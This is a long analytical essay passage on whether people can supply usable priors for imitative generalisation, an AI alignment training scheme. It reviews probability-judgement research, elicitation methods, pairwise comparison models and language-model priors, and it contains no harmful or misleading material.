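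People's stated probabilities also break the rules of probability in consistent ways across studies. In the best-known example, from Tversky and Kahneman (1983), participants read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and then ranked statements about her by probability. In some versions, more than 80% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". Judging two claims together to be more probable than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

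Some of the effect comes from how the question is asked. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) reviews experiments in which people bet on the statements instead of ranking them, and reports fallacy rates of 10% to 50%. Asking how many of 100 women like Linda would be bank tellers lowers the rate to between 20% and 40%. The fallacy also occurs without a misleading character sketch. In the paper's own two experiments on Irish weather, people gave pairs such as "cloudy and cold" a higher probability than one of the two parts in 49% and 46% of cases.

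In imitative generalisation, a longer text makes more claims and so should usually have a lower prior. But if labellers commit the conjunction fallacy and find a text more plausible when it includes fitting details, the search will favour texts that include them.

The probability people give a claim also depends on its wording. According to Tversky and Koehler's support theory (1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, and listing the parts of a description draws attention to them and raises the total. Zhu and colleagues give the example of "a lawyer" and "a tax, corporate, patent, or other type of lawyer", which cover the same people but receive different probabilities. Listing typical cases tends to raise the estimate, while listing rare ones can lower it. When people judge each part separately, their estimates usually add up to more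 than their estimate for the whole, and the excess grows with the number of parts. So two texts that say the same thing can have different priors, and a search over texts will find the wording with the higher prior.

Base-rate neglect, another standard finding, may do less damage. In Tversky and Kahneman's taxi problem, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. The probability that it was blue is 41%, but people typically answer 80%. They fail to combine the prior with the evidence, a step that a computer does in Christiano's scheme. The same habit could still distort people's separate judgments of the prior and the likelihood. A labeller asked how plausible a text is may think about how well it matches the photographs they remember, which is a likelihood. The computer would then count that evidence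 twice.

### Noise or small samples?

Whether developers can correct these errors depends on what causes them. Two accounts explain many of the same results without assuming that people ignore the rules of probability.

In Costello and Watts's account, probability theory plus noise, a person estimates the chance of rain by recalling past days and counting the wet ones. Now and then they misread a wet day as dry or a dry day as wet. If P is the estimate they would give with perfect recall, and d is the chance of misreading any one day, their average report is:

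(1 − 2d) × P + d

With d at 5%, a probability of 90% is reported as 86% on average, and a probability of zero as 5%. Reports move towards the middle because there are more dry days to misread when rain is rare, and more wet days when it is common. The formula also explains why the reports for five mutually exclusive parts, judged separately, add up to more than the report for the whole. The excess is 4d on average, or 20 percentage points here. Reports for two exclusive events that cover every possibility still add up to 100% on average, as they do in experiments. The conjunction fallacy appears because individual reports vary around their average. If "cloudy and cold" is almost as probable as "cold", people will report a higher probability for the pair nearly half the time.

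Costello and Watts tested this by combining estimates so that the distortions should cancel. Probability theory requires P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) to be zero. Across 83 people, this expression averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale, although the same people committed the fallacy in half their answers. The result was less clear in the second experiment, with 66 people, where the expression averaged −3.90 and a similar one averaged 3.82. Costello and Watts emphasise that the two together average −0.01, but each is more than three standard errors from zero if the answers are treated as independent. People with a higher estimated d also committed the conjunction fallacy more often (a correlation of 0.57). Part of that correlation may come from how d was estimated, because four of the six expressions used rise when a person overrates a conjunction.

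The simple version of the account has trouble explaining how often people commit the conjunction fallacy in the Linda problem, since it allows a rate of at most 50%. *Noisy probability judgment, the conjunction fallacy, and rationality* (Crupi and Tentori, 2016) uses newer experiments to dispute the account's explanation of the fallacy. Costello and Watts have since allowed more noise for conjunctions than for single events, which makes rates above 50% possible.

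Zhu and colleagues think the pull towards the middle is deliberate, in the sense that it makes a small sample more useful. In their account, the Bayesian sampler, a person recalls or imagines N cases, of which S are successes, and reports:

(S + β) / (N + 2β)

The constant β represents a prior belief about probabilities in general and plays the same role as the imaginary throws at the coconut shy. The sampler's average reports are exactly the same as the noise account's whenever d = β / (N + 2β). The accounts differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day, so Zhu and colleagues asked about those. With 59 participants and closely linked pairs ("icy" and "frosty", "normal" and "typical"), seven of eight test expressions departed from zero, as the sampler predicts and the noise account does not. With 84 participants and loosely linked pairs, the same expressions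 stayed near zero and could not distinguish the accounts. The sampler better explained the average answers of 40 of the 59 participants and 52 of the 84. Which account better explained the spread of individual answers depended on how large a mental sample the researchers allowed. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) extends the sampler account to confidence and response times.

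Either way, collecting more answers is not enough. If d is 5%, someone whose underlying probability is 10% will report 14% on average, and a thousand reports will average 14% too, because the random slips produce a systematic error. A developer who knows d can recover the 10% by averaging the reports, subtracting d and dividing by 1 − 2d. If the noise account is right, better records or clearer questions should reduce d. If the sampling account is right, the remedy is to get people to consider more cases, perhaps by giving them more time or higher pay. Correcting any single answer would then be a mistake, because the person's adjustment made it a better guess.

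Even the direction of the correction is uncertain. *Probability Theory Plus Noise* (Costello and Watts, 2018) concludes that noise pulls estimates of how often something happens towards the middle but pushes inferential judgements away from it. Judging how plausible a text is seems closer to inference than to estimating a frequency.

The accounts also make very different predictions about the likelihood question, "If this text is true, how plausible is this label?" Suppose that 2% of dogs in photographs are huskies, that the text about wolf-like dogs has a prior of 1 in 100,000, and that this text gives "husky" a probability of 95% for a certain photograph. With d at 5%, the sampler predicts an average report of 90.5%, while the noise account predicts about 7%. In the noise account, the condition is so improbable that nearly all the remembered cases that seem to satisfy it are misreadings,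 so the person's answer is almost what it would be without the text. Labellers with written instructions in front of them seem very unlikely to behave like this, and they probably do not answer by counting memories at all. But neither account has been tested on people following a text, and developers should not use a correction from either until that has been done.

### Asking for Prior(Z)

Weather experiments use probabilities that people meet every day. The prior of a text is usually far smaller. If Z makes 50 claims, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole has a probability of about 1 in 70,000. With 500 such claims it is about 1 in 10^48. (Whether anyone can build up the figure claim by claim is a separate problem.)

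People have no practice with very small probabilities, and the usual ways of asking don't let them state any. Costello and Watts's participants answered in whole numbers from 0 to 100, and about 55% of their answers were multiples of five. On that scale, the lowest positive answer is 1%, a log prior of −4.6. Anyone who wants to give a lower probability has to answer 0. The log of zero is minus infinity, so the search could never choose the text being judged, however well it fitted the data.

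A finer scale would not help much if reports have a floor. In the noise account, with d at 5%, a text with a prior of 1 in 100,000 and another with a prior of 1 in 100 million both get an average report of about 5%, and the two averages differ by about nine parts in a million. If a labeller recalls 100 cases for each judgement, developers would need roughly 12 million judgements of each text to make the random error as small as that difference. The sampler has a floor as well, since a person who recalls N cases and no successes still reports β / (N + 2β). Zhu and colleagues estimate β at 0.27 from the probability words people use in ordinary English. With that β, a person would have to imagine about 27,000 cases without a success to report 1 in 100,000. A labeller can therefore consider the wolf-like dog a thousand times more probable and still state almost the same probability for both texts.

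Checking the answers is harder still. Meteorologists can be paid by a scoring rule, a formula that rewards a forecast once the outcome is known. Under the logarithmic rule, the reward is the log of the probability given to what actually happened. Someone who believes that rain has probability p and reports q expects to score:

p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This is highest when q equals p, so a labeller does best by reporting honestly. But the rule needs an outcome, and Z seldom has one. For example, no later event will settle whether a long guide to dog breeds, with its simplifications and exceptions, was true. Taken literally, nearly every useful text contains something false, so a labeller paid on whether each text was true should give almost all of them a probability close to zero.

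Even if someone could settle every text, the incentive to report probabilities accurately would be weak. Suppose developers pay $100 for each nat of score. A labeller who believes a text has a probability of 1 in 100,000 but reports 1 in 100 million expects to lose only about 0.6 cents. Some schemes don't need outcomes because they reward answers based on what other people say, but they are designed to elicit honest answers, and a whole group can honestly make the same mistake.

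### What expert elicitation offers

Engineers and regulators have a similar problem when they need probabilities for rare events, such as the failure of a dam. In Roger Cooke's classical method, experts estimate each unknown quantity by giving the values they think it has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. They do the same for seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. If an expert is well calibrated, then out of 20 seed questions, about one true answer should fall below their 5% value, nine between their 5% and 50% values, nine between their 50% and 95% values, and one above their 95% value.

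Each expert's score is the probability that their counts would depart from that pattern at least as far as they did if their stated probabilities were right. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62, while an overconfident one with 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores about 0.00014. The method multiplies this score by a second one, which rewards narrow, informative ranges, to get the expert's weight in the combined answer. If the two experts' ranges were equally informative, the first would get about 4,500 times the weight of the second. The method can also drop poor performers.

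SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, combines experts' judgements through discussion instead of weights. The experts study the same evidence and make private judgements, and then a facilitator leads a discussion of why their judgements differ. The group then agrees on the distribution that an impartial observer might reasonably hold after listening to them. SHELF uses practice questions to train the experts rather than to rank them.

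Much of this could carry over to a prior for texts. Developers could build seed questions from old datasets for which somebody has since labelled new cases. They would show labellers several sets of instructions that fitted the old data equally well, ask which was the most plausible, and check which one worked on the new cases. This would test whether people favour hypotheses that generalise, without anyone having to declare a text true. Labellers who did well could get more weight. SHELF's practice of having people explain their disagreements would also help when one labeller knows a relevant fact that another does not.

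The extreme probabilities would not carry over. To confirm that claims a labeller rates at 1 in 100,000 are true no more often than that, developers would have to check about 300,000 of them and find none true. Seed questions also have to resemble the real ones. A person's good record on questions about dogs is little evidence of good judgement about protein folding, and old, settled examples are hardest to find for the texts people most need help with.

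### Barnes's reply to the objection

A commenter on Barnes's post argued that only the human prior stops the search from filling Z with particular claims about the world, and that people are very bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements, which is the main reason for having science. Barnes agreed that people are not necessarily good at this, but replied that there is no better source than the best prior of an amplified human, meaning a person with AI assistants. If such people thought the neural network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it, so in theory using the human prior should be better than using the network's.

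She also thought that scientists mostly collect data and measure likelihoods, but still need a prior to choose the simple theory from the endless number that fit the data. That is right, but the scheme is meant for cases like the huskies, where more data of the same kind cannot make up for a person's poor judgement.

Barnes's main argument is that someone who can use either prior should do at least as well as someone who has to use the network's. But the extra option helps only if people pick the better prior more often than the network's prior is the better one. Suppose that across 100 problems the human prior would generalise better in 40 and the network's in 60. A person who picks the better prior 80% of the time gets 80 problems right. A person who picks it 55% of the time gets 55, fewer than the 60 they would get by always using the network's prior.

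A person can't tell from D which prior is better, because both may lead to texts that fit D perfectly. They would have to test the priors on D*, but they don't have its labels. So they have to judge which prior is more plausible without data, when their judgements of plausibility are already in doubt. AI assistants can point out considerations that the person missed, but someone still has to weigh them.

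A track record would partly solve this. If networks had repeatedly beaten people on new kinds of protein, a sensible biologist would defer to the network on the next kind. A labeller who had seen networks confuse animals with their backgrounds would not defer on huskies. Barnes's reply seems sound wherever people have such a record. It is weakest for the questions Christiano designed the scheme for, which nobody can check, such as whether a model is reporting what it knows or only what its trainers like to hear. Deferring on those questions also brings back the possibility he feared, that a hypothesis could predict well and then fail when it matters, and average accuracy does not capture that risk.

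The reply claims only that an assisted human's prior is better than the alternatives. Christiano assumed that the prior is reasonable, and even the best available prior could be too poor for the scheme to work. The experiments support the commenter's doubts about whether people can state their priors more than doubts about whether they have them. People predicted film takings about as well as a Bayesian with the full records, but they did so without stating any probabilities.

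## Are ratios and comparisons easier, and what do they lose?

A labeller who cannot say whether a text has a prior of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100 million may still be able to say that it is a thousand times more plausible than another text. Christiano noted that people might find such a ratio, Prior(Z)/Prior(Z′), easier to report, and that the search would work just as well with it.

The search only has to decide which of two candidates scores higher. Z beats Z′ if this total is positive:

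log [Prior(Z) / Prior(Z′)] + Σ [log f(y | x, Z) − log f(y | x, Z′)], summed over every case (x, y) in D

Any unknown factor that inflates all of a labeller's priors equally cancels in the ratio, so developers don't need to know what the priors of all possible texts add up to. The factor also cancels when Z is a distribution over hypotheses, because the weights in a distribution add up to 1 and the factor therefore changes every candidate's score by the same amount.

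Ratios also avoid the floor on stated probabilities, since "a thousand to one" is easy to write down, but they still depend on people's sense of magnitude. Someone who says "a thousand to one" when the rest of their beliefs imply a million to one reports 6.9 nats instead of 13.8.

Choosing the more plausible of two texts demands less of a labeller than estimating a ratio. But the labeller would give the same answer whether that text was twice or a million times as plausible, so developers who want the ratio have to infer it from how often people choose each text.

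### Sampling from a prior through choices

*Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (Sanborn and Griffiths, 2007) showed how a series of choices can do this. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods draw samples from a distribution by moving repeatedly from one point to another. In this version, a computer shows a person the current object and a slightly altered one. The person picks one, the computer proposes an alteration of that object, and the process repeats. After enough rounds, each object should appear in the chain of choices in proportion to the probability the person gives it.

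The condition is that the person picks the new object x* over the current object x with probability:

p(x*) / [p(x*) + p(x)]

Suppose A is three times as probable as B. The person leaves A for B a quarter of the time and B for A three-quarters of the time. Moves in the two directions are equally frequent when the chain spends three times as long at A as at B, which is the correct ratio. Only the ratio matters here too, so p can include any unknown constant factor.

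The condition is a strange one to ask of a good judge, who would surely pick A every time. Sanborn and Griffiths therefore allow for people who are more or less decisive, by raising each probability to a power γ:

p(x*)^γ / [p(x*)^γ + p(x)^γ]

When γ is 1, this is the original rule. As γ grows, people pick the more probable object more often, and the chain samples from p^γ instead of p. When γ is 2, the 3 to 1 ratio becomes 9 to 1. If a person always picks the more probable object, the chain moves to the nearest peak and stays there, so their choices show which object is more probable but not by how much.

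In the first experiment, participants learned to tell drawings of ocean fish, whose heights varied evenly over a range, from drawings of farmed fish, whose heights followed a bell curve. They then chose which of two fish came from the farm, and the researchers compared the resulting chains with the curve they had taught. Of the 50 people recruited, 40 gave usable data, and most of the others were excluded because their three chains never crossed. The average heights matched the taught ones well, but the spread was usually too wide, which Sanborn and Griffiths attribute either to errors of perception or to a γ below 1. For a bell curve, a γ of 0.5 would widen the standard deviation by 41%.

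Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010), in *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, examined how other habits of choice would affect the results. A tendency to stay with the current object slows the chain but does not change the distribution it converges to. In their simulations, a tendency to pick the new object left the peaks roughly in place but widened them. They conclude that when γ is unknown, the method recovers the order of the probabilities but not their ratios.

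Each choice also reveals little, and exploring a large space through small alterations is slow, as *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020) points out. Its alternative works on one dimension of an object at a time, such as the height of a fish, but texts have no such dimensions.

### Priors over friendships and maps

In a different kind of chain, people fill in the missing part of an object instead of choosing between whole objects. *Quantifying Humans’ Priors Over Graphical Representations of Tasks* (Bravo Hermsdorff, Pereira and Niv, 2018) used this method to study what people expect networks to look like. Some participants were told which pairs of neighbourhoods in a city shared a border, with some pairs hidden, and drew in the missing borders. The computer then hid a random part of the completed map and passed the rest to the next person. Other participants did the same for trails in a nature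 park, friendships at work or friendships in a school class.

This is iterated learning, the technique Yeung and Griffiths used to estimate priors about causes. It requires people to share a prior and to answer by sampling from their posterior. Researchers usually discard the early answers in each chain, because the starting point still influences them. Bravo Hermsdorff and colleagues instead fitted a prior using all the answers together. In simulations with a known prior, this estimated the prior more accurately than discarding the early answers did.

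For networks of five people or places, the fitted priors predicted held-out answers better than a model in which links are independent and equally likely. They raised the average probability given to an answer by about 31% for friendships at work and 46% for trails. The priors differed more between social and spatial networks than between the two stories about the same kind of network. However, the data were thin, and a prior fitted to one story predicted that story's answers less well than a prior fitted to all four.

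Bravo-Hermsdorff (2023), in *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks*, reported a larger set of experiments, with over 1,200 participants and 15,000 answers. In all four stories, people expected a smaller share of the possible links to exist as the network grew. They expected evenly spread links in networks of four or five, but a few well-connected hubs in networks of six or more. They showed a marked preference for triangles only in the social stories, where a triangle means that two friends of the same person are also friends with each other.

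Real social networks also contain many triangles, so this part of the human prior looks reasonable. The experiments show that people can reveal a detailed prior without stating a probability. Participants expected a bonus for right answers, although no right answers existed, and their actual pay depended partly on how engaged they were.

The method is hard to scale because the number of possible patterns of links grows from 34 among five people to about 12 million among ten. To make this manageable, the analysis relies on the assumption that patterns with similar numbers of links, hubs, triangles and other small shapes have similar probabilities. Nobody has a comparable list of features for texts about the world. Participants also seemed to lose interest in networks of ten or more people, and even a guide to dog breeds is much larger than those networks.

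### From choices to scores

Barnes's proposal in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* uses only people's choices, which developers would turn into scores using the method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). In that paper, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained language models to write summaries and continue stories in a given style. Labellers picked the best of four outputs, partly because people had struggled to give consistent absolute scores in early tests. In tests on artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

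With two options, the fitting method reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. Each text gets a score s, and the probability that a labeller picks A over B is:

1 / (1 + exp[−(s(A) − s(B))])

*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) notes that if s is the log prior, this is the same rule that Sanborn and Griffiths needed. The rule may suit pairs better than sets of four. Sanborn and colleagues cite evidence that it fits people's choices between two options well but does not seem to extend to choices among more than two.

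Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predicted choices, so the fit cannot determine the constant, but this is harmless because the constant cancels in the search. The fit also cannot determine the scale of the log prior. Labellers with decisiveness γ produce scores equal to γ times the log prior, plus a constant, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether a large difference in scores reflects a strong preference or high decisiveness.

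The scale matters because the search adds the prior to a log-likelihood, which is already in nats. Suppose text A leads text B by 15 nats in the prior, while the data favour B by 10 nats. A should win by 5. If the fitted scores are half their proper size, A's lead in the prior shrinks to 7.5, and B wins by 2.5. Any scale below two-thirds of the correct one reverses the result. A scale that is too large gives the prior too much weight. If A's true lead in the prior were only 8 nats, B should win by 2, but doubling the scale would make A win by 6.

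Ziegler and colleagues could ignore this problem. They rescaled their scores to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then subtracted a penalty for straying from the original language model, whose weight they could set by hand or adjust during training. But Bayes's rule fixes the weights of the prior and the likelihood at exactly 1. If the log priors of the candidate texts had a standard deviation of 10 nats, rescaling them the same way would cut A's lead from 15 nats to 1.5.

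Sanborn and colleagues describe one way γ could arise. A labeller's sense of each text's log plausibility varies from moment to moment, and they pick whichever text seems better at the time. The fitted scale then depends on how much these impressions vary. Halving the variation, perhaps by giving labellers more time, would double every fitted lead without changing what they believe.

Disagreement between people has a similar effect. If three-quarters of labellers choose A as more plausible and the rest choose B, A's fitted lead is log 3, or 1.1 nats, however certain each of them is. Such disagreement is common. In four-way comparisons of summaries and of positive story continuations, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% by chance. They agreed with their hired labellers 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on stories.

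Barnes would also use comparisons to train the likelihood network, by asking which of two labels is more plausible if the text is true. The unknown constant could differ from text to text and distort the ranking, but developers can remove it by making the probabilities of all the labels add up to 1. The scale would still be unknown. If both networks had the same wrong scale, the ranking would still be correct. In the example, halving both leads gives 7.5 against 5, so A still wins. But judging whole texts is very different from judging labels on photographs, and there is no reason to expect people to be equally decisive in both tasks.

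Developers could try to calibrate the scale with events of known probability. They might ask whether B is more plausible than A combined with a fair coin landing heads on its next ten tosses. A labeller who cannot decide is treating A as 2^10 times as probable as B, a lead of 6.9 nats, whatever their γ. A lead of 15 nats corresponds to about 22 heads in a row. But the labeller would need a feeling for the difference between 11 heads and 22, which is the factor of two in question. Adding coins to a text also invites the conjunction fallacy.

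### Large gaps and long chains

Even if γ is known to be 1, a direct comparison cannot measure a large lead. If A leads by 15 nats, labellers should pick B about once in 3.3 million choices, and if it leads by 7.5 nats, about once in 1,800. A thousand choices could easily be unanimous in either case.

The remedy is to compare neighbouring texts and add up the leads. Suppose developers find nine intermediate texts, which connect A to B in ten steps of 1.5 nats each. With 100 choices at each step, the standard error is about 0.26 nats per step and 0.8 nats for the whole chain. A thousand choices in total would be enough to show that the 15-nat lead outweighs the 10 nats of data.

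This calculation assumes the errors are independent. Independent errors partly cancel, so their typical total over k comparisons grows with the square root of k, whereas a bias that pushes every comparison the same way adds up in proportion to k. The table uses a random error of 0.3 nats and a shared bias of 0.1 nats per comparison.

| Comparisons in the chain | Typical random error (nats) | Shared bias (nats) |
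| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 3 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 100 |

Four times as many answers would halve the random error but leave the bias unchanged. A wrong scale is one kind of shared bias. If people judge each step to be half its true size, the total will also be half its true size, and using intermediate texts does not correct this.

A search that improves a text sentence by sentence also creates a chain of comparisons. Suppose each new sentence is about 80% likely to be true given the rest, so adding it should lower the text's log probability by about 0.2 nats. If labellers like the extra detail and judge the longer text 0.1 nats more plausible, each comparison is wrong by 0.3 nats, which would not look unreasonable on its own. After 50 sentences the error is 15 nats, as large as A's entire lead.

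### Comparisons that do not fit together

People may also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This could happen if they judge each pair by whichever feature is easiest to compare, such as the mechanism for one pair and the amount of detail for another. No prior can match all three answers, because a prior gives each text a single probability.

Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each in 70% of choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each preference implies a lead of 0.85 nats, so adding the leads around the circle makes A 2.5 nats more plausible than itself. With equal numbers of answers for each pair, the fitted model gives all three texts the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. If developers never ask labellers to compare C and A, the model puts A 1.7 nats ahead of C, although most labellers prefer C. The ranking therefore depends on which pairs the developers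 ask about. A search that moves to the winner of each comparison could go round the circle forever.

Developers can detect this problem by asking about some complete circles of comparisons, such as A against B, B against C and C against A, and checking whether the leads add up to roughly zero. But wrong scores can also pass this check. If labellers overrate every text in proportion to how much detail it contains, the leads will still add up to zero. They will also add up to zero if the scale is wrong by the same factor for every pair.

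Very different texts are harder to compare. Sanborn and Griffiths justify their choice rule by assuming that the two objects differ only slightly. Sanborn and colleagues add that asking which of two objects belongs to a category can confuse people when both obviously belong or both obviously don't. Long texts usually have this problem, since a labeller asked which of two breed guides is true might reasonably answer "neither".

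For categories, Sanborn and colleagues suggest asking which object is the better example, and the fish experiments gave usable results with that wording. For texts, this seems a poor substitute for asking which is more probable. Linda is a better example of a feminist bank teller than of a bank teller, and that impression leads people to misjudge which description is more probable. Keeping the texts similar, so that the labeller judges only a changed sentence, makes each question clearer but the chain longer.

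### Predicting the person's judgements

Christiano thought it might be acceptable to ask people to judge the prior each time the search evaluates a text. Barnes's version instead relies on the prior network to predict those judgements.

Ziegler and colleagues give some evidence of how many answers a predictor needs. In one test, they replaced the labellers with a known scoring rule for positive reviews and let the system learn the rule only from comparisons. With 20,000 to 60,000 comparisons, it did nearly as well as a system trained on the rule itself. With human labellers, 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach a style of writing, and the researchers used 60,000 for summaries.

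They also tested whether it helps to keep collecting human judgements as the language model's outputs change. For summaries, labellers preferred the system trained with fresh judgements 71% of the time over one whose predictor was trained only on judgements of the original model's outputs. Fresh judgements made little difference for style. Imitative generalisation is probably more like the summary task, which supports Barnes's plan to keep collecting judgements while the search runs.

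A good predictor still reproduces the labellers' habits. The summarising models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. A predictor of priors could similarly learn that people trust texts written like textbooks.

Retraining causes a smaller problem, because each new version of the predictor can have a different constant and scale. A score from last week's version therefore cannot be compared with one from today's. Developers should rescore old candidates with the new version and keep a fixed set of texts to check whether the scale has drifted.

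### Priors elicited from language models

Language models can answer comparisons far more cheaply than people, so developers might want to use a model's prior in place of a human one. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, on tasks that psychologists had already given to people. In one task, GPT-4 saw a man's current age and predicted how long he would live. The researchers then drew a new current age at random between 1 and that prediction and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task.

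GPT-4's priors looked similar to people's for causes, coin tosses and everyday quantities, including lifespans and film takings. Zhu and Griffiths judged the similarity by eye because the human results were available only as graphs. For everyday quantities, the peaks of the distributions matched, but the rest sometimes did not. The clearest exception was the length of pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate and GPT-4 predicted more appropriately. A model that corrects a human error is useful for forecasting but imitates the human prior less well.

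The recovered priors explained GPT-4's other judgements only slightly better than a flat prior did. For causes that produce an effect, the correlation was 0.86 with the recovered priors and 0.85 with the flat prior. For causes that prevent an effect, it was 0.79 with the recovered priors and 0.72 with the flat prior, but the typical error was a little larger with the recovered priors.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) showed that one of these results might not reflect a prior. GPT-4's chains of coin tosses ended close to all heads or all tails, which looks like a prior that most coins are completely biased. But a model that just repeats the proportion in the last set of tosses would give the same result. Given 3 heads in 10 tosses, it predicts 30% heads, and the computer generates the next 10 tosses at that rate. Eventually a set comes out all heads or all tails,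 and the chain stays there. With this model, chains that start with 3 heads in 10 end at all heads 30% of the time.

A chain that samples from a prior should reach the same distribution wherever it starts, so Cui and Yu varied the starting point for six models. GPT-4o mini failed the test for coins, behaving almost exactly as if it were repeating its input. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 passed, and none of their results implied that coins are completely biased. All six models passed the test for lifespans. Psychologists had found the same two-sided pattern for proportions in people, so some human results may need this check too.

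*PriorProbe* (2026) identifies another weakness in iterated learning. The researcher chooses the likelihood that generates each new round of data, and if the participant assumes a different one, the chain can settle on a distribution that is not their prior. In the lifespan task, for example, the computer generates data as if one were equally likely to meet a man at any age in his life.

More recent comparisons of models with people are less encouraging. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), the distribution of models' initial beliefs differed significantly from people's in 10 of 12 tests, and the highest correlation between a model's answers and people's was 0.31. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and models estimated the probability that the man in a scenario was the pilot. People's answers averaged about 77%, GPT-4o's about 87%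 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 93%.

All three leaned the same way, so asking for a simple choice would have made them look alike. But in log odds, Claude's average is about 2.6 nats from even and people's is about 1.2, so using Claude's answers to estimate the strength of people's preference would roughly double it. The models' answers also varied much less than people's. The standard deviation was about 3.5 percentage points for Claude and 15 for people, so a thousand answers from one model would not show where people disagree.

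More capable models now exist, and they may match people better or worse than the models in these experiments did. The experiments also cover ages, coins and opinions, which are far simpler than the texts a search would produce. Developers could reasonably use a language model to suggest which pairs of texts to show people. Before letting the model answer in people's place, they would have to compare its answers with people's on the same kind of text, including how strongly each prefers one text to another.

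## Can a prior for a long body of claims be built from judgements about a few?

A labeller has to read and understand a whole text to state its probability or compare it with another text. They can do that if Z is a few pages long, but if Z is the library that Christiano imagined, they can judge only a few of its claims at a time. The scheme then needs a way to combine those judgements into a single figure for Prior(Z).

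### One figure for a thousand claims

Taken literally, Prior(Z) is the probability that every claim in Z is true. If any claim is certainly false, Prior(Z) is zero. Otherwise, it depends on how probable each claim is and how strongly the truth of each claim depends on the truth of the others.

Suppose Z makes 1,000 claims, each with a probability of 0.99. If the claims are independent, Prior(Z) is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, which is about 4.3 × 10^−5. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses the same example and rounds the answer to 10^−5. If the claims are either all true or all false, Prior(Z) is 0.99. The two log priors differ by about 10 nats, even though each claim has the same probability in both cases.

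Most texts fall between these extremes. The table assumes that the 1,000 claims form equal groups, that the claims within a group are all true or all false, and that the groups are independent.

| Independent groups | Prior(Z) | Log prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| 100 | 0.37 | −1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.000043 | −10.05 |

Grouping the sentences wrongly would mislead the search. If the computer treats every sentence as independent, it penalises a breed guide five times for explaining one idea in five ways, and may rank it below a short rule about white pixels. If it treats all the sentences as one group, a text can add more claims without any further penalty.

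Z can have an even lower prior than it would if its claims were independent. In a raffle with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, the claim that a given ticket will lose has a probability of 0.99. If the 100 claims of this kind were independent, they would all be true 37% of the time. But one ticket must win, so a Z that contained all 100 would have a prior of zero.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that a few relevant passages are enough to make a prediction. The prior, however, depends on every passage, including those no labeller will ever consult.

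Asking for comparisons removes only part of the difficulty. Suppose Z and Z′ differ in a single claim, c in one and c′ in the other, and call everything they share R. Then:

Prior(Z) / Prior(Z′) = P(c | R) / P(c′ | R)

The probability of R cancels, so nobody has to estimate it. But the labeller still has to judge c and c′ assuming that R is true, and R may be almost the whole library.

### From huskies to tomatoes

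If the claims in Z fell into clear groups, a labeller could judge one claim from each and a computer could multiply the results. In *Learning the Smooth Prior* (2022), the safety researchers Geoffrey Irving and Evan Hubinger explain why the claims probably don't fall into such groups. The document is mainly notes that Irving wrote at DeepMind in January 2021, followed by an exchange with Rohin Shah and some remarks by Hubinger.

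Irving assumed that Z would be a generative network that produces statements on request, perhaps with a probability attached to each. People could also ask it what it means by "husky" or "fluffy", since the truth of a statement depends on what its terms mean. He thought people might be able to give probabilities to individual statements, but he did not see how to combine them.

His example starts from Barnes's description of a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. The next statement replaces "looks quite like" with "very similar to", another replaces "large" with "big", and another is that huskies are closely related to wolves. A much later statement is "Tomatoes are usually red." Suppose each statement has a probability of 0.9. Any selection of the husky statements also has a joint probability of about 0.9, because they are nearly the same claim. Adding the tomato statement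 reduces it to about 0.81, because that statement is almost independent of the others.

Neural networks represent text as points in a continuous space, so there should be a path of small steps from the statements about huskies to the statements about tomatoes. Each statement on the path is almost equivalent to the next, even though the two ends are unrelated, so any boundary between a husky group and a tomato group would separate two statements that belong together. A statement also doesn't depend on a fixed number of neighbours, because smaller steps always produce more of them.

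Such paths exist for at least some kinds of sentence. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) trained a network on about 80 million sentences from e-books, most of them fiction. The network learned to map each sentence to a region of a continuous space and to turn points in that space back into sentences. Bowman and colleagues then picked two points at random and generated sentences along the straight line between them. The intermediate sentences were almost always grammatical, and neighbouring ones often shared a topic and vocabulary. One path moved from a man's silence to the quiet of a moment, then to the dark and cold. An ordinary autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input without having to fill the space between examples, produced ungrammatical intermediate sentences.

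These results support a smooth path of sentences better than a smooth path of probabilities. Bowman and colleagues found that the space mostly captured syntax, such as the number of words and their parts of speech. On one path, a sentence placing something over thirty years ago comes directly before one placing something six years ago, though the two can't both be true of the same event. On another path, "i can't do it" comes directly before "i can do it".

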